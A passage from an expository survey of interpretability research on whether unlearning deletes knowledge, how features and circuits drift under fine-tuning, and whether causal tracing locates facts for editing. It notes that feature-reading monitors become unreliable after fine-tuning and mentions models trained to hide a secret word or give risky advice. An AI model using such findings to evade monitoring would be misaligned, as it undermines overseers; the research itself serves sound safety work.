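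Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) measured only outputs in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They left the tested answers out of the further training data, so the model couldn't learn them there. In one test, the small model Phi-1.5 had unlearned facts about ten TOFU authors. The further training data mentioned some of these authors' books, but never the title the researchers asked for. After light unlearning, the model named the missing title in over 70% of cases. Heavier unlearning made this rarer. The titles are invented, so the model can't have worked them out from general knowledge.

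In the test on hazardous knowledge, answers scored 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 10 after gradient ascent, and 6.2 after further training on text that didn't contain them. It is harder to rule out here that the model reconstructed some of the answers from related science that nobody tried to remove.

A toy experiment by Hu and colleagues gives some idea of what survives unlearning. A model memorised lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then unlearned the lists until it never produced the pair. The researchers then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had occurred seven times in each original list, the model put "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test case. With three occurrences it did so in 23% of cases, and with one it never did. The unlearning had made both names less likely without breaking the link between them.

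*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that sharing sentence form with the forgotten text matters more for relearning than sharing its topic, which plays a limited role. Hu and colleagues had found that related text brings back more than unrelated text does, and others took "related" to mean on the same topic. The newer result would fit blocked access, because sentence form carries no facts but could restore the model's way of answering. But the outputs alone can't show whether the old facts are still intact at their original site.

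Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, measured outputs and activations. They used gradient ascent to carry out 100 removal requests in a row on Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model. At a moderate learning rate, its accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, and retraining on that text brought it to 80.0%. Accuracy on other text, which the model was supposed to keep, also fell, from 65.5% to 6.2%, and came back to 65.0%. The recovery on the forgotten text could be new learning, but the retraining data didn't contain the other text, so most of what the model needed for it must have survived.

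Activation measurements are consistent with this. Xu and colleagues measured how far each layer's activations had shifted along the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most. The average shift was 11.5 after unlearning and 1.4 after retraining. With a learning rate six times as high, the shift was 133 after unlearning and 105 after retraining, and accuracy on the forgotten text stayed at 2%. That model had lost nearly all its ability on both kinds of text, so it isn't an example of successful unlearning.

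Xu and colleagues came closer to irreversible forgetting with a method that changes only selected weights. It reduced accuracy on the forgotten text to 37.8%, and training on text the model was allowed to keep raised this only to 46.9%. In another setting, training on unrelated text raised accuracy from 27.8% to 31.5%. They call this forgetting "seemingly" irreversible, and they didn't retrain these models on the forgotten text itself.

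Overall similarity between activations is weak evidence about whether a model has learned a particular fact. Lee and colleagues tested centred kernel alignment, one of the similarity measures Xu and colleagues use, on 30 models that had learned the TOFU facts and 30 that hadn't. It scored 0.65 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### What is left in the weights

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the concept in the weights. Their paper, *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, was first released in 2024 as *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. They multiplied the output weight vector of a single MLP neuron by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens show what the neuron promotes. For one neuron in layer 20 of a seven-billion-parameter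 Llama 2 model, these include "Harry", "Pot", "Hog" and "Herm".

They call such a vector a *concept vector*, or a *parametric knowledge trace*. They collected 285 of them from two models and kept only those where adding noise to the vector damaged answers about its concept but not answers about other concepts. Then they applied several unlearning methods and compared the vectors before and after.

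Methods based on fine-tuning greatly reduced the models' ability to answer questions about the concept but hardly changed its vector. The cosine between the old and new vectors was 0.999, and the lists of top tokens were almost the same. However, the neuron fired less strongly on questions about the concept. Its average activation in Llama fell from 2.50 to 1.42 after one method, and some adversarial prompts raised it again. Hong and colleagues didn't test recovery through retraining, but their results are direct evidence for blocked access, meaning that the weights still hold the association but the network uses it less.

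This result may not generalise far, because the benchmark includes only concepts with a clear vector of their own and covers only MLP layers. Destroying the vector lowered question-answering scores by 50% to 70%, so other weights must also contribute to the answers, and unlearning may have changed those. A short fine-tuning run also moves most single vectors very little, regardless of its effect on behaviour, so a cosine of 0.999 is less surprising than it looks.

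Lee and colleagues tested whether the model can still *use* what is left. They compare three models: the full model, which learned the invented facts, the comparison model, which never saw them, and the unlearned model. At a given layer, they replace the full model's residual stream, at the positions where it predicts the answer, with that of the comparison model. The log-probability of the answer falls, and the size of the drop shows how much the full model encodes there that the comparison model lacks. They repeat this with the unlearned model's residual stream and take the ratio:

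erasure at a layer = drop with the unlearned model / drop with the comparison model

The ratio is capped between 0 and 1. It is near 0 if the unlearned model still encodes the fact, because the full model can then continue from the unlearned model's activations without trouble. In one example, where the answer was "historical fiction", the comparison model caused a drop of 0.838 at layer 11 and the unlearned model caused a drop of 0.088, so the ratio was about 0.1. A fixed readout, which applied the original model's final scoring step directly to the same layer, wrongly indicated complete erasure. Unlearning had changed the form of the activations too much for the fixed readout to detect the answer, but the full model's later layers could still extract it.

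Averaged over layers and questions, training the model to say "I don't know" scored 0.25 in its best configuration, while two other methods scored 0.82 and 0.87 in theirs. Lee and colleagues put the boundary between models with and without the knowledge at 0.77. Some unlearning therefore does much more than block access to the knowledge, at least for invented facts in a small model, although a high score can also come from general damage to the activations.

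Two other studies suggest that the change often occurs late in the network. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that activations before and after unlearning were very similar in the first two-thirds of the layers, then diverged sharply. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to test whether the original features could be restored, and found that most methods leave the information recoverable in intermediate layers.

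### Where the recovered knowledge sits

If unlearning only blocks access, the recovered answer should come from the old site. Lee and colleagues found indirect evidence for this. One epoch of retraining was enough to bring back the answers but changed their internal erasure score little, which suggests that retraining reconnected existing knowledge to the output instead of storing a new copy.

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) checked the site directly in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, using two-layer networks small enough to read. The networks learn to detect logical clauses, such as whether inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on, and the first-layer weights show which neurons encode which clause. The researchers removed one clause by gradient ascent or by subtracting a *task vector*, the weight change from extra training on that clause. Both methods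 stopped the network from detecting the clause but left its encoding almost unchanged.

They then trained the networks only on the other clauses. Within 60 epochs, the missing clause came back in 46% of the runs after gradient ascent and in 83% after task-vector subtraction. For each neuron and clause, they compared the weight change that retraining made with the change that would exactly undo the erasure. After task-vector subtraction, an average of 96% to 100% of the length of the retraining change lay along the line of the change that would undo the erasure. For a clause with four inputs, a random change would average about 42%. So the networks went back towards their old encoding, and the clause returned to the neurons that had encoded it before.

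For comparison, Kodama and colleagues also trained new student networks to imitate the original on everything except the target clause. When trained on that clause, the students took a median of 17 epochs to learn it, compared with 7 after gradient ascent and 10 after task-vector subtraction. They never learned it when trained only on other clauses. But they also failed to learn it when trained on all the clauses, including the target, possibly because their new encoding left little room for another one. That encoding, rather than the missing knowledge, may therefore explain some of the difference in speed. In a large language model, researchers can't identify the original encoding from the weights in this way unless they put the knowledge at a known site themselves.

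## Comparing features and circuits before and after fine-tuning

Pruning or unlearning a concept is meant to remove it. Most changes to a trained model have other purposes, such as teaching it to follow instructions or handle a new subject, and they usually leave its existing concepts usable, though the locations of those concepts may drift. Several groups have compared a model before and after ordinary fine-tuning, and how much movement they found depends a lot on what they measured.

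### Similar activations, different features

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google chat model with 26 layers, each on a different task. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving school maths problems, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The first three had 2,000 training examples each, and tool calling had 50. Chopra then ran new texts from the same task through each model before and after training and compared the residual stream activations. Chopra also used an SAE trained on the original model to turn both sets of activations into *codes*, which list how active each of 262,144 features is.

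The table gives the cosine similarities at the end of training, where 1 means the same direction.

| Task | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, codes | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence pairs | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Maths | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

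The activations look almost unchanged, while the codes at layer 22 look very different. Both can be true, partly because activations with a cosine of 0.96 still differ noticeably. The angle between them is 16 degrees, so the new activation has a component perpendicular to the old one that is 28% of its own length. Activations also tend to share a large component that changes little from text to text. Suppose this component is 10 units long and a concept adds 1.4 units at right angles to it, making the activation (10, 1.4). If fine-tuning reversed the concept's contribution, the activation would become (10, −1.4), and the cosine between the two would still be 0.96.

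The SAE can also turn small shifts into large ones. It computes a score for each feature and sets the score to zero if it is below the feature's threshold. Take five features with a threshold of 1:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores | 1.5, 1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.5, 0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1 |
| Code | 1.5, 1.1, 1.1, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0, 1.1, 1.1 |

No score changed by more than 0.2, and the cosine similarity between the two lists of scores is 0.99. But two features switched off and two switched on, so the cosine similarity between the codes is only 0.48.

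The two measures therefore have different scales. Codes that share no active feature have a cosine of 0, whereas the cosine between activations with a large common part never gets close to 0. Comparing the scales would require both similarities for pairs of unrelated texts, which Chopra doesn't report. At layer 22, tool-calling training moved the activations slightly more than refusal training did but changed the codes much less, so the changes in the codes aren't simply magnified changes in the activations.

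Both numbers average over everything the model encodes in a text, so neither measures the location of a concept. Fine-tuning a model to judge sentence pairs, for example, will probably change what it encodes in its late layers, even if every concept keeps its old direction. A changed SAE code can mean that a concept became active or inactive in this text, or that its direction moved away from the one the SAE learned. The code similarity is the more useful warning for someone whose monitor reads SAE features, because it shows how much those readings change.

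Chopra also concludes that refusal training, unlike the other tasks, mainly disrupts features in early layers. Chopra counts 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 that turn on or off when the original activations move along the main directions of change. But the method lists ten features for every direction it selects as unusual, and it selected three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so the count only reflects the number of directions. The same is true for the other three tasks. By both similarity measures, refusal training changed layer 22 more than layer 7, as the other tasks did.

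### A frozen dictionary on a fine-tuned model

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, found much larger changes in CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors and gives matching pairs similar vectors. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photos, and compared the vectors before and after.

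One of their measures was centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its linear form, it starts with a table K that holds the dot product of every pair of images' vectors in the first model, after subtracting the average vector. A second table L holds the same for the second model. Then

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

which is the cosine between the two tables. It is 1 if both models treat the same pairs of images as similar. Since a rotation leaves every dot product the same, CKA can be 1 even if no saved probe works any more. A low CKA means that training did more than rotate or rescale the vectors.

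They also applied an SAE trained on the original model to the other models without adapting it. They measured the share of the original model's features that were preserved and the fraction of variance the SAE failed to reconstruct, which would be 1 for an SAE that always outputs zeros.

| Model | CKA with original | Unexplained variance | Features preserved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
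| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on moving the vectors | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the old dictionary did worse than one that predicts nothing, and about 80% of the features were missing. Morelli and colleagues describe this as erasing about 80% of the model's concepts, but the last row is a reason to doubt that description. With the penalty, a third of the features changed even though the geometry stayed almost exactly the same and the old dictionary still worked well. This SAE keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features for each image, so a feature can drop out when the scores of others rise above it, even if its own score is unchanged.

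Accuracy on other image collections also fell less than one would expect if most concepts had been lost. These tests use the fine-tuned image encoder with category directions from the original text encoder. Average accuracy on four collections was 86.7% for the original model and 83.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, so many of the old directions must still have worked. However, the 83.1% figure comes from another group's fine-tuned model, and the collections mostly show everyday objects like those in ImageNet, so the model may have lost more of its rarer concepts.

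The drift was also unnecessary for learning the task. The model trained with the penalty classified 82.8% of ImageNet photos correctly, compared with 81.3% for the ordinarily fine-tuned model and 68.3% for the original model. So how far the representation moves depends on the training method as well as on what the model learns.

Adapting a model without changing its weights alters feature activity even less. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP models that others had adapted by adding a few trained vectors to the input. On a flower dataset, accuracy on the trained classes rose from 56% to 88%. About 11 features per class were highly active both before and after adaptation, and almost none were highly active only before or only after. The gain came mostly from connecting existing concepts to the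 right classes. The main exception was satellite photos, for which about seven features were highly active both times and about four only after adaptation.

### Separating a stale dictionary from a changed model

A frozen SAE can fail because the model has lost a concept or because the concept now has a different direction. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, tried to distinguish these causes. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B on each model's own text, then repeated this with the new model's text for five generations, which is harsher than ordinary fine-tuning. By the last generation, the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict real text, was 2.1 and 1.5 times that of control models given the same amount of further training on real text.

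For every generation, they tested the original SAE unchanged and a copy that they trained further on the new model's activations. The difference in reconstruction error is the cost of using an out-of-date dictionary:

staleness cost = error of the old dictionary − error of the adapted dictionary

Suppose activations vary in two dimensions, with variance 4 along a main direction and 1 across it, and a dictionary can keep only one direction. The best dictionary keeps the main direction and leaves an error of 1. If training turns the main direction by 30 degrees, the best new dictionary still leaves an error of 1, but the old one leaves 4 × sin² 30° + 1 × cos² 30° = 1.75. The extra error of 0.75 arises because the old dictionary is out of date, not because the activations have become harder to describe.

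In both models, the old SAE steadily worsened relative to the control, and adapting it removed most of the difference. The activations had mostly moved away from the dictionary, but a similar dictionary could still describe them. In Gemma, the old SAE kept working well at layer 5, did somewhat worse at layer 12 and failed badly at layer 19.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features mean what they used to. Suppose one feature has the value 1 when a concept is present. A second dictionary could represent the same concept with two features, each at 45 degrees to the first and each with the value 0.71. The two dictionaries reconstruct the activation equally well, and a probe that reads all the features can find the concept in either. But a monitor that reads only one feature gets a weaker signal from the second dictionary, mixed with whatever else that feature responds to.

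Gupte and colleagues found that in Pythia, the information was still there after they adapted the SAE but was spread over more features. Probes that read the SAE's full code did about as well as in the control model, while probes that read only the best one or few features did worse. In Gemma, adapting the SAE largely restored the performance of these small probes too. They did only one training run per model and type of data, so some of the differences between the two models could be due to chance.

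The concepts behind the missing CLIP features could therefore still be present, but have rotated to a new direction, spread over several features or dropped just below the cut-off. Morelli and colleagues used only the original dictionary, so they can't distinguish these cases from concepts that were really lost.

### How far the representations of known entities move

SAE codes and CKA cover everything in the activations at once. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, instead followed the representations of entities the model already knew facts about. They taught the small language model Qwen 2.5 1.5B up to a million invented facts, such as that the made-up city Bergadena is in Greece. In other runs, the invented places had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" for names. For known entities that weren't in the training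 data, they measured

drift = average of (1 − cosine between old and new activation)

at the end of the entity's name in layer 14, a middle layer.

With 10,000 new facts, drift rose to about 5% in the first epoch, whether the places had random identifiers or city-like names. Kaplan and colleagues attribute this rise to the model learning the question format. Drift then stayed at 5% (an angle of about 18 degrees) with random identifiers but rose to about 11% (about 27 degrees) with city-like names. Accuracy on known facts fell from its peak by 2 percentage points with random identifiers and by 10 with city-like names. The model thus retains most known facts after an 18-degree shift, perhaps because part of the shift is the same for all entities and preserves the differences between them.

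They explain the difference with a simple model of memory. Each place has a vector k, and each country has an output vector u. To learn that a new place is in country a, training changes the score of country y for an old place by approximately

learning rate × u_y·(u_a − ū) × k_new·k_old

where ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan, in proportion to how similar the two places' vectors are. Random identifiers have less similar vectors and do less damage. When Kaplan and colleagues made the names gradually more city-like, forgetting increased in the same order as the similarity the original model assigned to them.

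Penalizing changes to the model's output probabilities kept drift near 5%, even with city-like names, and greatly reduced forgetting. This supports a link between drift and forgetting but doesn't establish which causes which. The forgotten facts may still be in the weights, since the researchers note that fine-tuning could have damaged only the model's ability to recall them.

### Components and connections

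Researchers can also compare two versions of a model by their circuits. Head 9.6 after fine-tuning is the same set of weights as head 9.6 before, with updated values, so researchers don't need a dictionary to match the components. They can check whether the same components still do the job and whether the same connections link them.

The earlier evidence mostly showed continuity. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examined *entity tracking*, the ability to remember which things in a text belong together, such as which object is in which box. Models fine-tuned on mathematics were much better at this than the original model, but mostly used the same circuit. When the researchers ran only the original circuit's components inside the fine-tuned models, those components outperformed the full original model. The fine-tuned models improved mainly because they handled information about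 the correct entity's position better.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that such continuity should be expected when a model can already do the task. They chose arithmetic and other maths tasks on which their models initially performed badly. For example, Pythia-1.4B solved 18% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300, and full fine-tuning raised this to 79%.

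To find a circuit, they gave the model a normal prompt and a corrupted one, for instance with the plus sign changed to a minus. They scored each connection between two components by

score = |(value on the corrupted prompt − value on the normal prompt) · average gradient|

The gradient measures how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in the value a connection carries, so the score estimates the effect of replacing that value without a separate run for each replacement. The top 5% of connections by score made up the circuit. The researchers repeated this at several points during training, counted the components and connections that entered or left the circuit between checkpoints, and averaged these changes as a percentage of the original number.

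Fine-tuning changed connections two to three times as much as components. The new components were mostly in the middle and later layers, the changed connections were mostly in the middle layers, and the early layers changed very little. Connections also changed more than components in two larger models from other families, with full fine-tuning, and with three methods that train only a small number of parameters. The changes shrank as accuracy levelled off.

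The ratio partly results from the counting method. A component stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its connections does. If a head has 20 connections in the circuit and training replaces 10 of them, this counts as 20 changes to connections (10 removed and 10 added) and none to components. Connections that score close to the 5% cut-off can also leave and return several times, and each exit or return adds to the total.

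Some of the changes seem to matter for learning. Wang, Hu and colleagues gave extra trainable parameters to the five layers where connections had changed most. Across five runs of each setup, accuracy on the same sums averaged 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they gave the extra parameters to five random layers.

It remains unclear how much connections differ without any training, but *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) provides a useful baseline. It studies anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls a model's estimate towards it. Base models and their instruction-tuned versions shared 64% to 66% of their top connections. Within a single model, the circuits for a low and a high number shared 66% to 71%. Instruction tuning therefore changed the top connections only slightly more than changing the number in the prompt did.

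Different connections can also carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits for different inputs shared a core of heads that copy repeated text but differed in other ways. Components can also appear more stable than they are. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compared an ordinary model with one in which most weights were zero. The models' lists of top heads overlapped a lot, but many heads had identical scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random instead of by a fixed rule.

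Fine-tuning can also shrink a circuit, so a connection that drops out may not be replaced. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits found after ordinary supervised fine-tuning were about half the size of those in the original models. Reinforcement learning may have a different effect. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) describes another group's finding that activity became less concentrated on a few connections after some kinds of reinforcement learning.

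*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) gives an example of partial change. It compares an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model with a model of the same design trained for cybersecurity, which has to decide whether to block PowerShell commands. Both models use the same early detector and pass its signal along a similar route. In the security model, however, a different head in layer 12 contributes most, and the model also associates particular commands with blocking. Someone monitoring the chat model could probably keep using the early detector for the security model, but would need to identify the strongest late head again.

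### One dictionary for two models

Training a new SAE on the fine-tuned model avoids a stale dictionary but creates a matching problem, since even two SAEs for the same model can learn different features. A *crosscoder*, which Anthropic researchers introduced for comparing models in 2024, learns one dictionary for both. It receives both models' activations on the same text and produces one list of feature activities f_j. It then reconstructs each model's activation with a separate set of directions, leaving out a constant:

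base activation ≈ sum of f_j × d_j(base)

chat activation ≈ sum of f_j × d_j(chat)

If both models encode a concept, its feature should have a direction of substantial length in each, and the angle between the two directions would show how far the concept has rotated. If the feature's direction in the base model has almost no length, the concept seems to exist only in the chat model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that most of these apparently new features were artefacts. Their standard crosscoder, trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, produced 3,176 chat-only features. The standard method keeps the number of active features low by adding a penalty proportional to f_j × (length of d_j(base) + length of d_j(chat)), which can hide a concept's presence in the base model in two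 ways.

It can shrink a weak direction to nothing. Suppose a concept contributes 2 units to the chat model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's, the feature's activity is 1, and the penalty is 1 per unit of length. For a contribution c, the crosscoder chooses the length x that minimises

(c − x)² + x

The best length is 1.5 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, because representing the 0.4 increases the loss more than leaving it out. The feature therefore looks exclusive to the chat model, although both models contain the concept.

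A crosscoder can also split one concept into two features. A shared feature with a length of 1 in each model has a penalty of 2 when its activity is 1. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with a length of 1 and an activity of 1, have the same total penalty, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

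To detect both problems, they tested how well each chat-only feature explains the base model's activations. For each model, they found the number that, multiplied by the feature, best fits the model's activations. They then divided the base model's number by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is about equally present in both. They calculated this ratio separately for the part of the activation that the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features failed the test.

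A crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the most active features, without penalising length, largely avoided these problems, because a split concept takes up two of the limited places instead of one. This version found features for refusing particular kinds of request, noticing false claims and answering personal questions. Minder and colleagues tested whether such features matter by adding them to the base model's activations and running the chat model's later layers on the result. Near the start of a reply, the more chat-specific half of the top features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while the other half closed 6%.

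A feature that passes these tests may still not be a new concept. Minder and colleagues point out that their method can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that now responds to different texts. They also concentrated on chat-only features and hardly examined the shared ones, for which the angle between the two directions would measure drift most directly.

### Small changes from narrow training

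Standard crosscoders tend to miss the effects of fine-tuning on a narrow topic. Such training may change the activations only slightly and on few texts, so a crosscoder reduces its training loss more by using its features for what the two models share. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) therefore added a loss term that rewards predicting the difference between the two models' activations, and reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that may explain this difference.

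They tested the method on ten models that other researchers had trained to behave in unusual ways, such as treating a false claim about baking as true, giving risky financial advice or hiding a secret word. For each of the ten models, the method found at least one feature that changed the unusual behaviour, while the best of the other crosscoders they tried did so for six.

Several of these directions also worked in the original model. It normally rejected the claim that professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F for cakes, but endorsed it when Kassem and colleagues added the direction to its activations. They also induced harmful advice this way, and suggest that the original model already had this capability but normally didn't use it. The experiment shows that the original model's later layers could respond to the direction, but not that its earlier layers ever produced any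 activation along it, because the researchers added the direction themselves.

They also ran the method on two identical copies of a model to check for false discoveries. Each feature's direction had almost the same length in both, with one copy's share of the combined length between 0.492 and 0.506. This check is useful but easy to pass, because identical models produce identical activations on the same text. A harder test would compare the original with a copy trained further on unrelated text.

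### Which parts stay in place

The best-supported pattern is that early layers change least. It appears in Chopra's activations and codes, in Gemma after self-consuming training, and in the arithmetic circuits, so it doesn't depend on a single way of measuring. Part of the reason may be that every layer adds its own changes to the residual stream and later layers respond to those changes. Late activations would then move more even if training altered all layers' weights equally. Whatever the reason, early layers are safer for a monitor that reads activations, provided the concept is already readable there.

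The evidence that components keep their roles is fairly good for short fine-tuning on tasks the model can already do, but weaker for long training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) looked for the attention heads that make verbs agree with singular or plural subjects in Pythia models throughout pretraining. In the one-billion-parameter model, heads 15.7 and 15.2 contributed most at first, but head 13.7 had become the most important by step 18,000. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at step 143,000, and the leading heads often changed even after the behaviour had stabilised. Pretraining changes a model far more than most fine-tuning does, but a long series of updates might have a similar effect.

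Readings from late-layer SAE features clearly become unreliable after some kinds of fine-tuning. There is much less evidence that the concepts themselves have moved to other parts of the network, because an SAE dictionary that no longer fits the model, or the choice of threshold, can explain many of the changes. The claim that training rewires connections is the least certain, since the connections identified already differ between prompts in a single model. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters and fairly short supervised training, so they are limited evidence about leading models that go through long reinforcement learning.

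## Whether locating a fact tells you where to edit it

A developer who has found where a model recalls a fact will usually want to edit the weights there. Researchers also take a successful edit at a site as evidence that the fact is located there. Both inferences need a comparison with edits at other sites. When researchers made that comparison, edits at the other sites often worked just as well, so it isn't always clear what it would mean for a fact's location to move.

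### Causal tracing and the edit built on it

The best-known method for locating facts comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, *causal tracing*, runs the model three times on a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
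2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restoration run, they corrupt the subject again but put back one saved activation, at one token position and one layer. The later layers continue from there.

The effect of the restored state is

indirect effect = P(Seattle, corrupted with one state restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

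Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. When they restored only MLP outputs at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as they process its last token.

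To test this, they developed a weight edit called *ROME* (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes W, the second matrix of one MLP layer, which turns the activations of the layer's neurons into its output. ROME treats W as a memory that returns a value Wk for each key k. The key for the Space Needle, k\*, is the average pattern of neuron activations at its last token. The new value, v\*, is an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris". Gradient descent finds it, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". The edited matrix is

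W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

where C records how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output shifts by a fraction of the same change, (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k)/(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*). If C is the identity matrix, k\* has length 1, and the dot product of k\* with the Colosseum's key is 0.1, the Colosseum's output shifts by a tenth as much as the Space Needle's.

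This formula does not require W to have stored the old fact. If Wk\* were zero, the edit would still map k\* to v\*.

When ROME inserted false facts into GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the old one in essentially all cases, and for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that should keep the old answer, that answer remained more likely than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. On average, edits generalised best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, roughly the location identified by causal tracing. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where facts are stored.

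ROME's successors include PMET, AlphaEdit and MEMIT, which spreads the edit over several layers. According to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), they too rely on causal tracing. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

### Tracing does not predict which edits succeed

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, but the layer with the strongest tracing effect differs from fact to fact. If that layer is where the fact is stored, an edit should work best on facts whose strongest effect is in the edited layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with six billion parameters, completed correctly. Many of these facts had their strongest tracing effect in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the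 layers that ROME and MEMIT edit (4–9).

They edited each fact separately at nine different layers and measured success by

rewrite score = (new probability of the false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

They also rescaled the tracing effect so that 1 means full recovery. In one example, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so a restoration that raised it to 0.462 would score 0.5. They restored five adjacent layers at a time to get clearer effects.

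At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, edits were slightly *less* successful for facts with a large tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then used regression to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explains:

| Predictor | Variance explained |
| --- | --- |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
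| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once you know which layer is being edited, also knowing the tracing result for the particular fact barely helps you predict whether the edit will succeed.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variance probably comes from the last layer. The scores varied little across the other layers, which left little for tracing to explain. Scores on paraphrased prompts are a better test because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of their variance. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%, which is still a small gain.

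Hase and colleagues looked for a kind of edit whose success tracing would predict better. They tried erasing the true answer, strengthening it, making the model give the answer it gives on the noisy prompt, and making it give the correct answer on that prompt. They used ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. For erasure, the task closest to unlearning, tracing never added more than 0.3 percentage points to the explained variance in edit success. The largest gain was 3.2 points, for making the model give the correct answer on the noisy prompt, which closely imitates tracing. The results also held for a second dataset, for GPT-2 XL, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero.

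### How an edit can work where the fact isn't stored

Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If that is right, a successful ROME edit to a layer shows that the layer can store the fact, but not that it stored the fact before the edit.

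On this view, tracing may still correctly show where the network carries the information, but that doesn't tell an editor where to change it. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) gives a similar account of sign errors in mathematics. Several layers write the sign along a shared direction, so when an intervention misses some of them, the rest compensate.

A more mechanical explanation comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They show that an intervention can create a new pathway to the output instead of changing the one the network uses. In their toy network, an input x produces three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and the output is

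y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The network normally outputs x, which reaches the output only through h₃. The first hidden value varies with x but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. If we run the network on x = 1 but replace the activation's component along (1, 1, 0) with the one from a run on x = 5, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if the intervention had changed the stored input, but h₃ is still 1.

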